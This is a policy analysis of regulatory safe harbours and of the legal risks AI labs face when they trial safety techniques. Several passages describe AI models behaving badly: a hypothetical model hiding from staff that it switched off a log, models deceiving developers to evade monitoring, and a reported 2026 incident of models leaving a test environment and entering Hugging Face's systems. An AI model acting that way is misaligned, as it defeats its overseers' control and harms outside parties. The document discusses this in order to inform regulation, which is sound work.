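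The comparison cannot show that the Audit Policy caused the reduction, because a factory might hire a better environmental manager who both discloses old violations and maintains the tanks properly. Matching factories on past inspections would not reveal that. Factories also report their own toxic releases, but one that had just promised to audit itself would probably report them more fully, so the true reduction would be larger than the measured one. The study does rule out the view that firms usually disclose violations and then carry on as before.

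In the final version, published under the same title, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that disclosers had improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. They therefore thought the lighter enforcement that followed was warranted.

### The part played by inspectors

Leniency seems to work better when companies still expect inspectors to visit. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) found that organisations were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had poor records or had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

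These findings are compatible. A company that knows an inspector could arrive in any year has a reason to keep its audits running, but one that signs up only because the regulator has already threatened it may lose interest once the threat ends. This is an argument for bank supervisors to offer a promise before an examination finds a problem, and to keep examining the bank afterwards.

Stafford found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose, and suggested that some did so to reduce later enforcement. The EPA never promised fewer inspections in return. Toffel and Short interviewed inspectors who disagreed about what a disclosure meant, so a company could not know how its own inspector would interpret one. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that disclosed, while another said that a facility with one mistake was probably making others.

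Disclosers received 17 percent fewer inspections on average, but most inspections remained, so the study does not support stopping them altogether.

### Protecting the audit or forgiving the violation

American states offered companies two further kinds of protection, and the comparison between them is probably the most useful evidence for anyone drafting an assurance. Under a privilege law, authorities generally cannot use a company's environmental audit report as evidence against it, but the company can lose this protection if it doesn't diligently correct the violations the audit finds. Under an immunity law, a company that reports a violation pays no penalty for it.

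Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared toxic emissions before and after states adopted laws rewarding self-audits. They used 22,408 observations covering 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, and allowed for national trends and for lasting differences between industries and states.

Privilege reduced emissions by about 8 to 16 percent of the average, depending on the model. Complete immunity increased them by about 4.5 to 12 percent, which fits Dana's warning about immunity. A company with privilege can investigate freely, but regulators can still penalise it if they prove the violation by other means.

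Of the 22 states with complete immunity, 20 also had privilege. If the two effects add together, emissions in those 20 states were about 4 percent lower than they would have been with neither law, but higher than they would have been with privilege alone.

The overlap also weakens the study. Only four states had privilege without immunity and two had immunity without privilege, so Guerrero and Innes had limited means of separating the effects. States that passed such laws may also have differed from the others in ways that changed over time. The evidence on partial discounts, like the EPA's, is less consistent. Guerrero and Innes estimated that these discounts reduced emissions, but the result was not statistically significant in every model. In the abstract of the final version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), they report only the benefits of privilege and the harm from sweeping immunity.

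Privilege also has a drawback that emissions figures don't measure. A regulator who cannot use an audit report may find it harder to prove a serious case, and someone made ill by the pollution might want the same report. Full privilege over the invented bank's trial results would be hard to accept, because they consist largely of suspected crimes that the bank has a duty to report. A narrower privilege could protect only the comparison between the old and new systems.

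### Medicine: protection for following the guideline

A medical safe harbour protects doctors from malpractice claims if they followed a designated guideline, such as one on how to diagnose chest pain. Bovbjerg and Berenson (2012), in *The Value of Clinical Practice Guidelines as Malpractice “Safe Harbors”*, thought guidelines held promise for reducing wasteful defensive medicine (care provided mainly to avoid lawsuits). They were more cautious about whether such a scheme was practical.

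*Greatest Impact of Safe Harbor Rule May Be to Improve Patient Safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) examined how a safe harbour would have affected closed malpractice claims in Oregon. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor* reports that the claims dated from 2002 to 2009 and that the rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only 1 percent of them. Healthcare Dive puts it at three claims out of 970, or about 0.3 percent. On either figure, the safe harbour would have changed very few outcomes.

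The rule changes a result only if a suitable guideline existed, the doctor followed it and the doctor would otherwise have lost. A doctor who followed a respected guideline has a good defence even without the rule.

Kachalia and colleagues saw more potential in the claims where doctors had departed from a guideline, because some patients might have avoided injury if the promise of legal protection had persuaded their doctors to follow it. But the researchers were studying old files, so they could not tell whether doctors would have changed their behaviour. A doctor who ignores a guideline because of time pressure or habit may not change for a legal defence that is rarely needed.

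Real experiments with safe harbours in medicine have produced little evidence that they work. Maine ran the best-known one in the 1990s. Participating doctors in four specialties could use compliance with state-approved guidelines as a defence, but patients could not use the same guidelines to prove negligence. Doctors hardly ever used the defence, and the state found no measurable effect on claims or insurance premiums. Several other states passed their own versions. A review for MedPAC (2010), which advises Congress on Medicare, still listed guideline safe harbours among the less tested reforms.

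Oregon's study was part of federally funded planning for a possible programme and did not evaluate an existing one. A State of Oregon task force on medical liability also recommended that legislators consider opening the state's confidential error-reporting programme to physician practices. This would resemble NASA's reports much more than a safe harbour, because it rewards people for revealing mistakes, whichever treatment they chose.

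### Would a guideline safe harbour discourage new methods?

A safe harbour for doctors who follow guidelines would probably discourage the use of better new treatments at first. Jane's method injures 20 of every 1,000 accident victims, while the customary treatment injures 50, but a guideline will normally recommend the customary treatment until somebody has good evidence for hers. Until then, doctors who use the customary treatment would have a firm defence for their 50 injuries, while Jane would have to argue over each of her 20. The safe harbour wouldn't in itself worsen her legal position, and in Maine patients could not have cited the guideline against her. But it would make the worse treatment legally safer for the doctor, which is enough to discourage a cautious hospital from switching.

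Once a guideline recommends Jane's method, the same safe harbour helps it to spread. Doctors who were waiting for legal protection can now adopt the method, while those who keep using the old treatment lose their protection. So a safe harbour of this kind may slow the invention of better methods but speed up the adoption of proven ones. The size of each effect depends on how quickly guideline writers respond to new evidence.

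A bank regulator could easily repeat this mistake by publishing a list of approved monitoring systems and protecting banks that use them. Banks would buy from the list, and a small company with a better detector would struggle to find a bank willing to test it. A regulator that wants trials has to protect a way of testing, such as a parallel run with agreed limits, regardless of which technique the bank tests.

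### Finance: what investors' money measures

In the UK's financial sandbox, the FCA supervises limited tests with real customers. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2024), the best-known study of a financial sandbox, found that firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering and that their probability of raising any capital rose by half. Sandbox firms also survived longer and filed more patents.

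The FCA chooses which firms to admit, so simply comparing them with other firms would partly measure its skill at picking good ones. To address this, the researchers compared firms that had just entered with firms that the FCA admitted in later groups. They also compared sandbox firms with similar firms that never entered. This is better evidence than anyone has for the 2018 bank statement, though it cannot account for every difference in when firms chose to apply.

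The researchers attribute the extra money to investors learning more about the firms and to entry lowering the cost or uncertainty of dealing with regulators. The second effect is what an assurance is supposed to achieve, and it suggests that outsiders believe a regulator's involvement reduces risk.

But investors care about the risk of losing their own money. They will pay more for a firm that can reach the market sooner, whether or not its product treats customers well. Suppose two payment companies leave the sandbox, and one spends £1 million a year on checks that prevent £3 million of fraud against other companies' customers. If it can't charge for that benefit, its profits are lower and investors may well prefer its rival. The company that raises more capital can grow faster, so any flaw in its product reaches more people.

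Survival and patents don't measure safety either. A firm can last for years while harming its customers, and can patent a method that makes a product more profitable but no safer. To measure safety, researchers would have to compare fraud losses, complaints, compensation or missed crimes, and adjust for firm size, because a firm that raised more money will usually have more customers who might complain.

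### What each authority promised and what improved

| Scheme | Promise | What the authority could still punish | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | No fine or suspension for inadvertent violations that people report within 10 days | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents and further violations within five years | More than 10,000 reports a month; effect on accidents unknown |
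| Flight-data monitoring | No use of the data in enforcement | Crimes and deliberate acts | Effect on accidents unknown |
| EPA Audit Policy | Lower fines for violations that companies find, disclose and correct | Serious harm, repeated violations and the profit from breaking the law | 20% fewer accidental releases at disclosing facilities, mainly those with clean records |
| State audit privilege | No use of the audit report as evidence | Violations that regulators prove by other means | Toxic emissions about 8–16% lower |
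| Complete state immunity | No penalty for violations that companies report | Violations that companies do not report | Toxic emissions about 4.5–12% higher |
| Guideline safe harbour | A defence for doctors who follow the guideline | Negligent care outside the guideline | About 1% of claims or fewer would change; effect on patients untested |
| UK sandbox | Supervised testing, sometimes with relief from the FCA's own discipline | Breaches of other laws and harm to customers | 15% more capital; effect on safety unknown |

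Only the environmental studies measured a physical harm and compared it with outcomes elsewhere. Their results favour protecting the search for problems over forgiving whatever problems are found. This supports the earlier model's distinction between narrow and blanket relief, although toxic emissions are very different from bank monitoring and the estimates depend on a particular period in American law.

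The schemes come from different fields but attach fairly similar conditions to their promises. The FAA and the EPA both exclude the worst conduct, limit repeated use and expect people to act quickly. Immunity laws generally set looser conditions than the EPA, and they are the only scheme in the table under which the measured harm increased. It is hard to know how much of the increase came from the looser conditions and how much from the complete waiver of penalties.

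The results for firms with poor records are discouraging. Assurances seem to help organisations that already have working controls, but regulators would still need inspections and penalties for firms like TD Bank.

Pilots reported mistakes, factories looked for violations of existing rules, doctors followed established advice, and most sandbox firms tested commercial products. None of these authorities was mainly asking people to replace an old safeguard with an unproven one. The studies therefore give a regulator fairly good guidance on how to treat old problems that a trial exposes, but very little on how to treat a firm whose new method fails.

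## What does an AI lab risk today when it tries a new safety technique?

An AI lab that tests a new safety technique fears, much as a bank does, that the trial may fail, expose old gaps or lead regulators to expect more. But a bank must report every suspicious transaction its new detector finds, while American state laws require a lab to report only a narrow class of incidents, and their fines are small relative to the lab's size. The larger risks come from EU fines, lawsuits and the US government's informal influence over when a lab can release a model.

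Three kinds of technique matter most here. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. A monitor scans a model's written reasoning or internal activity for signs that the model is deceiving its developer. A misuse filter blocks harmful requests or the model's answers to them.

### When a finding becomes a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote New York's RAISE Act to match California's law more closely, and the act uses the same thresholds. Enforcement starts in January 2027,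 according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois has passed a third law on the same pattern, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three are now enacted.

California and New York both require labs to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds involve actual harm, such as a lab losing control of a model that then causes a death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage.

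The fourth kind excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a lab does not have to file an incident report when its model deceives it in such a test. This is the closest thing to a safe harbour for safety testing in either law.

The exclusion helps a lab much less when it tries a new monitor. Suppose a lab runs one alongside its existing monitor on a month of ordinary work by its own coding agents. The new monitor finds three cases in which a model hid from staff that it had switched off a log. Nobody designed that work to elicit deception, so the exclusion doesn't apply, and the lab has to decide whether the cases show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

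California gives the lab 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours from the time it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are short for a lab that does not yet know how often its new monitor raises false alarms, although it can amend a report later. The rules also give a cautious lab some reason to look for deception in staged tests rather than in real work, where a finding would usually be more informative.

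Labs do have one advantage over banks, whose trials can reveal hundreds of late reports, because California's reporting deadline starts when the lab discovers a case. If the new monitor finds a six-month-old case, the lab's report is probably not late unless somebody at the lab noticed the case earlier.

Neither state offers labs what the FAA offers pilots, a promise not to use a report against whoever files it. Both exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but officials may pass them to other authorities. New York's oversight office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue the lab for a penalty.

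| Technique on trial | What the trial may reveal | Must the lab file an incident report in California or New York? | Main exposure otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | A model already on sale is more dangerous than older tests suggested | Not for the result alone | The lab's own promise to add safeguards at that level of danger |
| Monitor | Deception during ordinary work | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Questions about why the old monitor missed it |
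| Misuse filter | Harmful requests that the current filter let through | Only if a reportable harm followed | Public claims about the filter, and victims' lawsuits |

### Departing from a published safety policy

A large developer in California must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster, the state cut these penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

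Suppose a lab states in its framework that a filter screens every request about biology and stops 95 percent of the dangerous ones. The lab then runs a new filter in parallel. The old filter catches 1,000 dangerous requests and the new one catches 1,300, but the new one misses 100 that the old one caught. Together they catch 1,400, so the old filter stopped at most 71 percent of the dangerous requests.

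The lab has no duty to report the 400 requests that the old filter missed. But both states ban materially false or misleading statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception probably protects the original claim of 95 percent, if the lab relied on the best test it had. It would not protect the same claim repeated after the trial. The exception covers only statements, so it does not protect a lab that fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework.

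A parallel run does not breach this framework, because the old filter still screens everything. Using only the new filter for a tenth of users would breach it, unless the lab changed the framework first. The lab would then have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This rule is fairly generous, since the lab needs no one's permission to start the trial. Upstart did not have this freedom with its lending model. The lab may also redact details that would help attackers, as long as it describes what it has removed and keeps the full version for five years.

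A new dangerous-capability test can cause a more expensive problem, because labs promise in their frameworks to strengthen safeguards when a model reaches certain thresholds. If a better test puts a released model above a threshold that the old test put it below, the lab has to add the safeguards, withdraw the model or explain why the new result doesn't count. A lawyer might therefore advise the lab to name specific tests in its framework, or to keep the promises vague. New York requires the framework to describe the lab's approach "in detail", while California requires only that it describe the approach.

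Some provisions make testing easier. For example, a lab can give a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation without first publishing a transparency report, because this does not count as deploying the model.

### Who else can see the results

The results of a trial may not stay inside the lab. California requires large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks. Employees who work on these risks may tell the attorney general if they reasonably believe that the lab has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. A lab that ignores a bad result therefore risks being reported by one of its employees.

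Illinois will require large AI developers to have a yearly independent audit from January 2028, with rules on publishing the auditors' reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Labs may soon worry, as banks have, about how an auditor will react to a new method.

Injured people can sue under ordinary negligence law. New York's Act creates no private right to sue, and only the attorney general can recover penalties under California's, but both preserve other legal remedies. If one of the 400 users whom the old filter missed later hurt somebody, the victim's lawyers would want the list of those users, and the federal rule on safety measures taken after an injury would probably not keep it out of evidence.

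### The EU's year of good faith

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Makers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties.

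The European Commission gave companies that signed the Code something close to an assurance. In its questions and answers on the Code, it says that if signatories do not fully implement every commitment immediately after signing, then for the first year it will treat them as acting in good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". The Commission's *General FAQ* uses weaker wording. It says the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such a company to have broken its commitments under the Code, the same phrase American bank supervisors used in 2018 for pilots that expose old gaps. A lab that reads both pages cannot be sure which one the Commission would follow.

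The assurance suited a lab that was still building a safeguard, and presumably one whose first attempt did not work. It did not mention past failures that a trial might reveal. The Commission gave up little by offering it, because it could not yet fine these companies.

That power began on 2 August 2026, when the year of good faith ended. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix problems and require it to withdraw the model, a Chinese business newspaper reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A lab with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, hundreds of times the most California can seek for one violation.

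EU enforcement still leaves room for leniency. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies, expects these to continue and intensify, and would keep its formal powers for cases where voluntary compliance falls short. The Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets the amount. The Code's safety chapter also recognises that a company may achieve equal or better safety by other means.

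This is more useful to a lab that can already show its new technique works than to one still running a trial to find out. A lab could discuss its plan with the AI Office before the trial, but might wait some time for an answer. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Voluntary demands from Washington

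The United States has no federal law of this kind. In September 2026 six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House. Semafor called it "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On 3 December they agreed on dates for it. By the end of the year each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

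A lab cannot be fined merely for missing a voluntary deadline, but the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive business practice. A lab that puts an untested monitor on its public timetable may also find it awkward to announce six months later that the monitor doesn't work. The new standards could affect trials too, because once a lab has set a minimum standard, an auditor can ask why a trial departed from it.

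The government has stronger ways to apply pressure. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a bill requiring official approval before a lab can release an advanced model would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. If so, a worrying test result could delay a release, which would cost a lab far more than a state fine. Federal contracts may also give the government leverage. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described companies proposing safety ideas in August to keep those contracts coming, while lawmakers criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

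A lab might also hesitate to share an embarrassing result with CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, because it cannot be sure that only the centre's technical staff will see it. Officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The three bills in Congress

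Three bills would replace these informal arrangements, but none is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the labs.

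Hashim and colleagues mention no protection in any of the bills for a lab that runs a safety trial or discloses its findings. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, doesn't mention one either. The legislation it outlines would include incident reporting, civil penalties, due process and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Short summaries often leave out exceptions, so the full texts may contain some.

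The SAFE AI Act would increase one risk of testing by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That liability would probably encourage labs to isolate their tests better, and it follows the principle that people harmed by a trial should keep their legal claims. The resident evaluators would see failed trials as well as successful ones, so labs would want to know whether those evaluators could pass the results to officials who impose penalties. British firms had a similar concern when they asked the FCA to keep its AI testing programme separate from supervision.

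None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so even if Congress added an assurance, California's attorney general might still be free to act. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would instead have set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In September, senators were working on another bill that would override state AI laws and require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A lab might benefit from answering to fewer state authorities. But a general duty of care would make trial records more important, because a successful trial shows that a better precaution was available.

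### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That summer, other labs disclosed similar incidents that had occurred during security tests. These are the clearest examples of safety tests harming people or organisations that had not agreed to take part.

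A supervisor can give up only its own power to punish. If a model enters another company's system during a test, that company decides whether to sue for its losses, and prosecutors decide whether to bring criminal charges. American hacking law generally requires intent, though, and a lab that tried to contain its model could deny having any. If the model reached personal data, data protection authorities may also get involved, perhaps in several countries.

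A lab can reduce these risks itself by cutting the test off from the internet, checking the isolation before each run and getting permission from the owner of any outside system that the model might reach. Any assurance for security tests could reasonably require all three. An assurance that also covered careless containment would remove one of the lab's reasons to check the isolation.

State reporting rules might not cover such an incident. If nobody is hurt and the damage is limited, a break-in is reportable under SB 53 or the RAISE Act only if the model also deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, the lab might argue that the incident need not be reported because the test was designed to elicit the deception, though that argument would be weak if the test was meant to measure hacking.

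So labs have disclosed at least some of these incidents without a clear duty under those laws, and without being promised anything in return. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the SAFE AI Act. Both reactions are understandable, and tighter rules may well be justified, but another lab's lawyers could conclude that honest disclosure mainly leads to demands for more regulation.

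### Penalties, cost and competition

State fines are probably too small to stop many trials. Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a year to a lab's revenue, or about $2.7 million a day. Delaying its release by one day to finish a safety test would cost the lab more than California's maximum fine for one violation. A misuse filter that wrongly blocks harmless requests may drive away customers, and a monitor that reads everything a model does needs computing power that the lab could sell or use for research. A rival that skips these steps can release its model sooner.

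The larger penalties could deter a lab even if they are unlikely. A 1 percent chance of a €600 million EU fine is an expected cost of €6 million, which could outweigh the benefit of a modest trial. Damages from lawsuits have no fixed maximum. A government that can delay a release can also hurt a lab more than most fines would. If labs fear these consequences, a comfort letter from California alone would change little.

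There is even less evidence of such fear among AI labs than among banks. The best-documented case is Pfefferkorn and colleagues' finding on child sexual abuse material, but the risk there is a serious criminal charge. The finding therefore provides little evidence about monitors or filters, which are normally legal to test. The voluntary disclosures of 2026 suggest that fear of punishment does not always keep labs quiet. But the labs may have expected the news to come out anyway, since the companies whose systems the models had entered could have announced it.

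From January 2027, California must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same from 2028. These reports may show how often labs find serious problems, but they will not include the trials that labs decided not to run. To learn about those, a regulator would have to ask labs in confidence which tests they had cancelled or narrowed, and whether the reason was legal advice, computing costs or a release date.

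## Can rival AI labs get an assurance that lets them work on safety together?

A lab that fears its rivals will skip safety tests could agree with them that everyone will run the tests. In the United States, such an agreement raises antitrust questions, because antitrust law is based on the idea that customers do better when competitors decide separately what to sell and when. American labs can get some protection for joint research and for sharing information about cyberattacks. In September 2026, several of them began discussing an agreement to slow down or pause. They had no assurance covering such an agreement, and consumers sued them within a week.

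### Banned outright or judged by its effects

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors outright, or "per se", without asking why the companies made them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

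Labs that shared a test could show that it helped each of them sell a more reliable model, but a court would consider that evidence only under the rule of reason, not under the per se rule.

Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". So labs can probably argue that working together makes their products better, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not their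 customers. A lab would have to litigate for years to find out whether a court would agree.

### From shared tests to a joint pause

Suppose two labs have each built a monitor that catches some deception the other's monitor misses. They could cooperate in several ways, and the legal risk rises as each lab gives up more of its freedom to decide alone.

| What the labs do | What would worry their lawyers | Likely legal treatment |
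|---|---|---|
| Publish their test methods | Very little, since each lab still decides what to do with them | Normally lawful |
| Test each other's released models | Some contact between rivals, but about products already on sale | Rule of reason, low risk |
| Test each other's unreleased models | Each learns what the other will sell, and perhaps when | Rule of reason, higher risk |
| Share signs of an attack | The data may also reveal customers or business plans | Rule of reason, with an exemption for some cybersecurity information |
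| Agree on a minimum test score before release | The standard may delay products or shut out smaller rivals | Usually rule of reason, but riskier if it mainly sets release dates |
| Agree to stop developing a type of model | The agreement directly limits output | Possibly banned outright |

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have left out unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. They may also have wanted to protect trade secrets. A joint test does less for safety once customers are already using the model.

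Threat information matters most for "distillation", which means training a new model on an existing model's answers and can copy that model's abilities without its safeguards. Warning signs, such as network addresses and patterns of requests, are spread across many companies, so no lab sees the whole campaign. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it at all. Their greater caution about countermeasures makes some legal sense, because competitors who agree to cut off the same customer may face a group boycott claim.

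An agreed release standard is harder to classify. Suppose an executive order asks labs to give the government 30 days to examine a new model, and several labs would prefer to give it 90. None wants to do so alone, because a rival could release its model two months earlier. If they all agree on 90 days, the government can examine the models more thoroughly, but the labs have also agreed to delay their products. Antitrust fears would probably prevent such an agreement, according to Just Security, which uses much the same example.

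Companies have abused safety standards before. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to vote down plastic pipe, supposedly because it was a fire hazard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against one of them stand. A large AI lab could do something similar by proposing a test that only companies with huge computing budgets can afford.

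A joint pause is the riskiest arrangement, though much depends on its design. Alaga and Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a dangerous-capability test and tells the others, which then pause work on similar models until somebody has fixed the problem. Felstead compares several versions:

- If each lab decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
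- If each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the labs have a better defence. But one lab's failed test still reduces another lab's output.
- If the labs sign a formal agreement with each other, a court may treat it as a plain restriction of output and ban it outright.

The measures that would make a pause work would also make it easier to prove that the labs had agreed to one. A lab will stop only if it knows that its rivals have stopped too, so the labs need to notify each other, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats. A plaintiff would cite all of this as evidence.

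### The assurances available and whom they stop

A lab that wants comfort about a joint project has four places to look, one of which the agencies have withdrawn.

| Assurance | What it offers | Does it stop private lawsuits? | Main limit for AI labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intentions about a proposed arrangement | No | It often takes months |
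| Research joint-venture statute | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | No, but it makes them less expensive | It excludes limits on output |
| Cybersecurity exemption | Sharing certain information is not an antitrust violation | Yes, for the sharing it covers | It does not cover most AI safety work |
| Competitor-collaboration guidelines | How the agencies would judge joint projects | No | The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 |

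**Business review letters** work much like no-action letters. The Justice Department states whether it now intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, but it may change its mind. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, offers similar advisory opinions. Neither stops customers or state attorneys general from bringing their own cases.

A letter could suit a standing programme of joint tests that the labs plan months in advance. It is less useful when a researcher finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model too, because the researcher needs to call the rival within days and the two labs may not know in advance what else they will have to discuss.

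Informal approval from officials offers even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies pointed out that government employees had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval did not give the companies immunity, because Congress had set out how companies could obtain immunity. The labs' voluntary safety accord with the White House would therefore probably not protect a side agreement between them about release dates.

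The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount.

Suppose several labs jointly develop a misuse filter, and a court later finds that the venture unlawfully made each lab's $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less for six months. Ten million subscribers would together have lost $60 million. The labs would normally owe three times that, $180 million, but under the statute they would owe only $60 million. That reduction is valuable, but it is hardly enough to reassure the labs' lawyers.

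Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the statute covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research. Just Security is more doubtful because much of the cooperation is too informal and urgent for the contracts that a notified venture involves. Felstead also notes that the statute expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, which means it would not protect an agreement to pause.

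In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing cybersecurity information. Companies remained uncertain, partly because the statement could not stop private or state lawsuits. Congress added the missing protection 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which sharing cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws".

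A lab could probably use this exemption to warn a rival about hackers trying to steal its model. It would have more trouble using it to share a test for deception or biological risk. The exemption is also temporary. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress revived it with a short extension, so a lab cannot safely rely on it for a permanent programme.

The agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors, since withdrawn, described "safety zones" in which they would not normally bring a case. For research, one zone required at least three independent efforts with comparable resources outside the collaboration. A joint project by two small labs might have qualified, but one that included all the leading labs would have had difficulty, since there might not have been three comparable efforts outside it. The safety zones also excluded agreements that are illegal per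 se, so they would never have covered a formal pause.

The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they considered outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, dissented. The withdrawal left labs' lawyers with one less document to cite when approving joint testing, though it did not make such testing illegal.

### A broader exemption for AI

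On 23 July 2026, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect labs that share information or help each other with six kinds of risk, including the development of biological and other weapons, serious threats to critical infrastructure, and a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable AI. It would also cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing a model, which no existing assurance covers.

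Under the sponsors' conditions, a lab would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. It would need internal controls to keep what it learned from being used for other purposes, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to make the risk worse.

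Suppose four labs agree to hold back new models for six weeks while they repair their biology filters. If a customer sues, the labs could use the bill's protection as a defence. But they would still have to prove their purpose in court, and one manager's email saying that the delay gives the company time to catch up could seriously weaken their case. The bill would therefore make lawsuits easier to defeat without preventing them. It would also protect a shared monitor for deception much more clearly than a shared test for political bias, because political bias is not among the listed risks.

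A Just Security article calls abuse of the bill "highly unlikely". Its writers had developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors. The bill's conditions do look fairly strict, but it is less clear whether they are loose enough for a cautious lab to rely on.

### What happened in 2026

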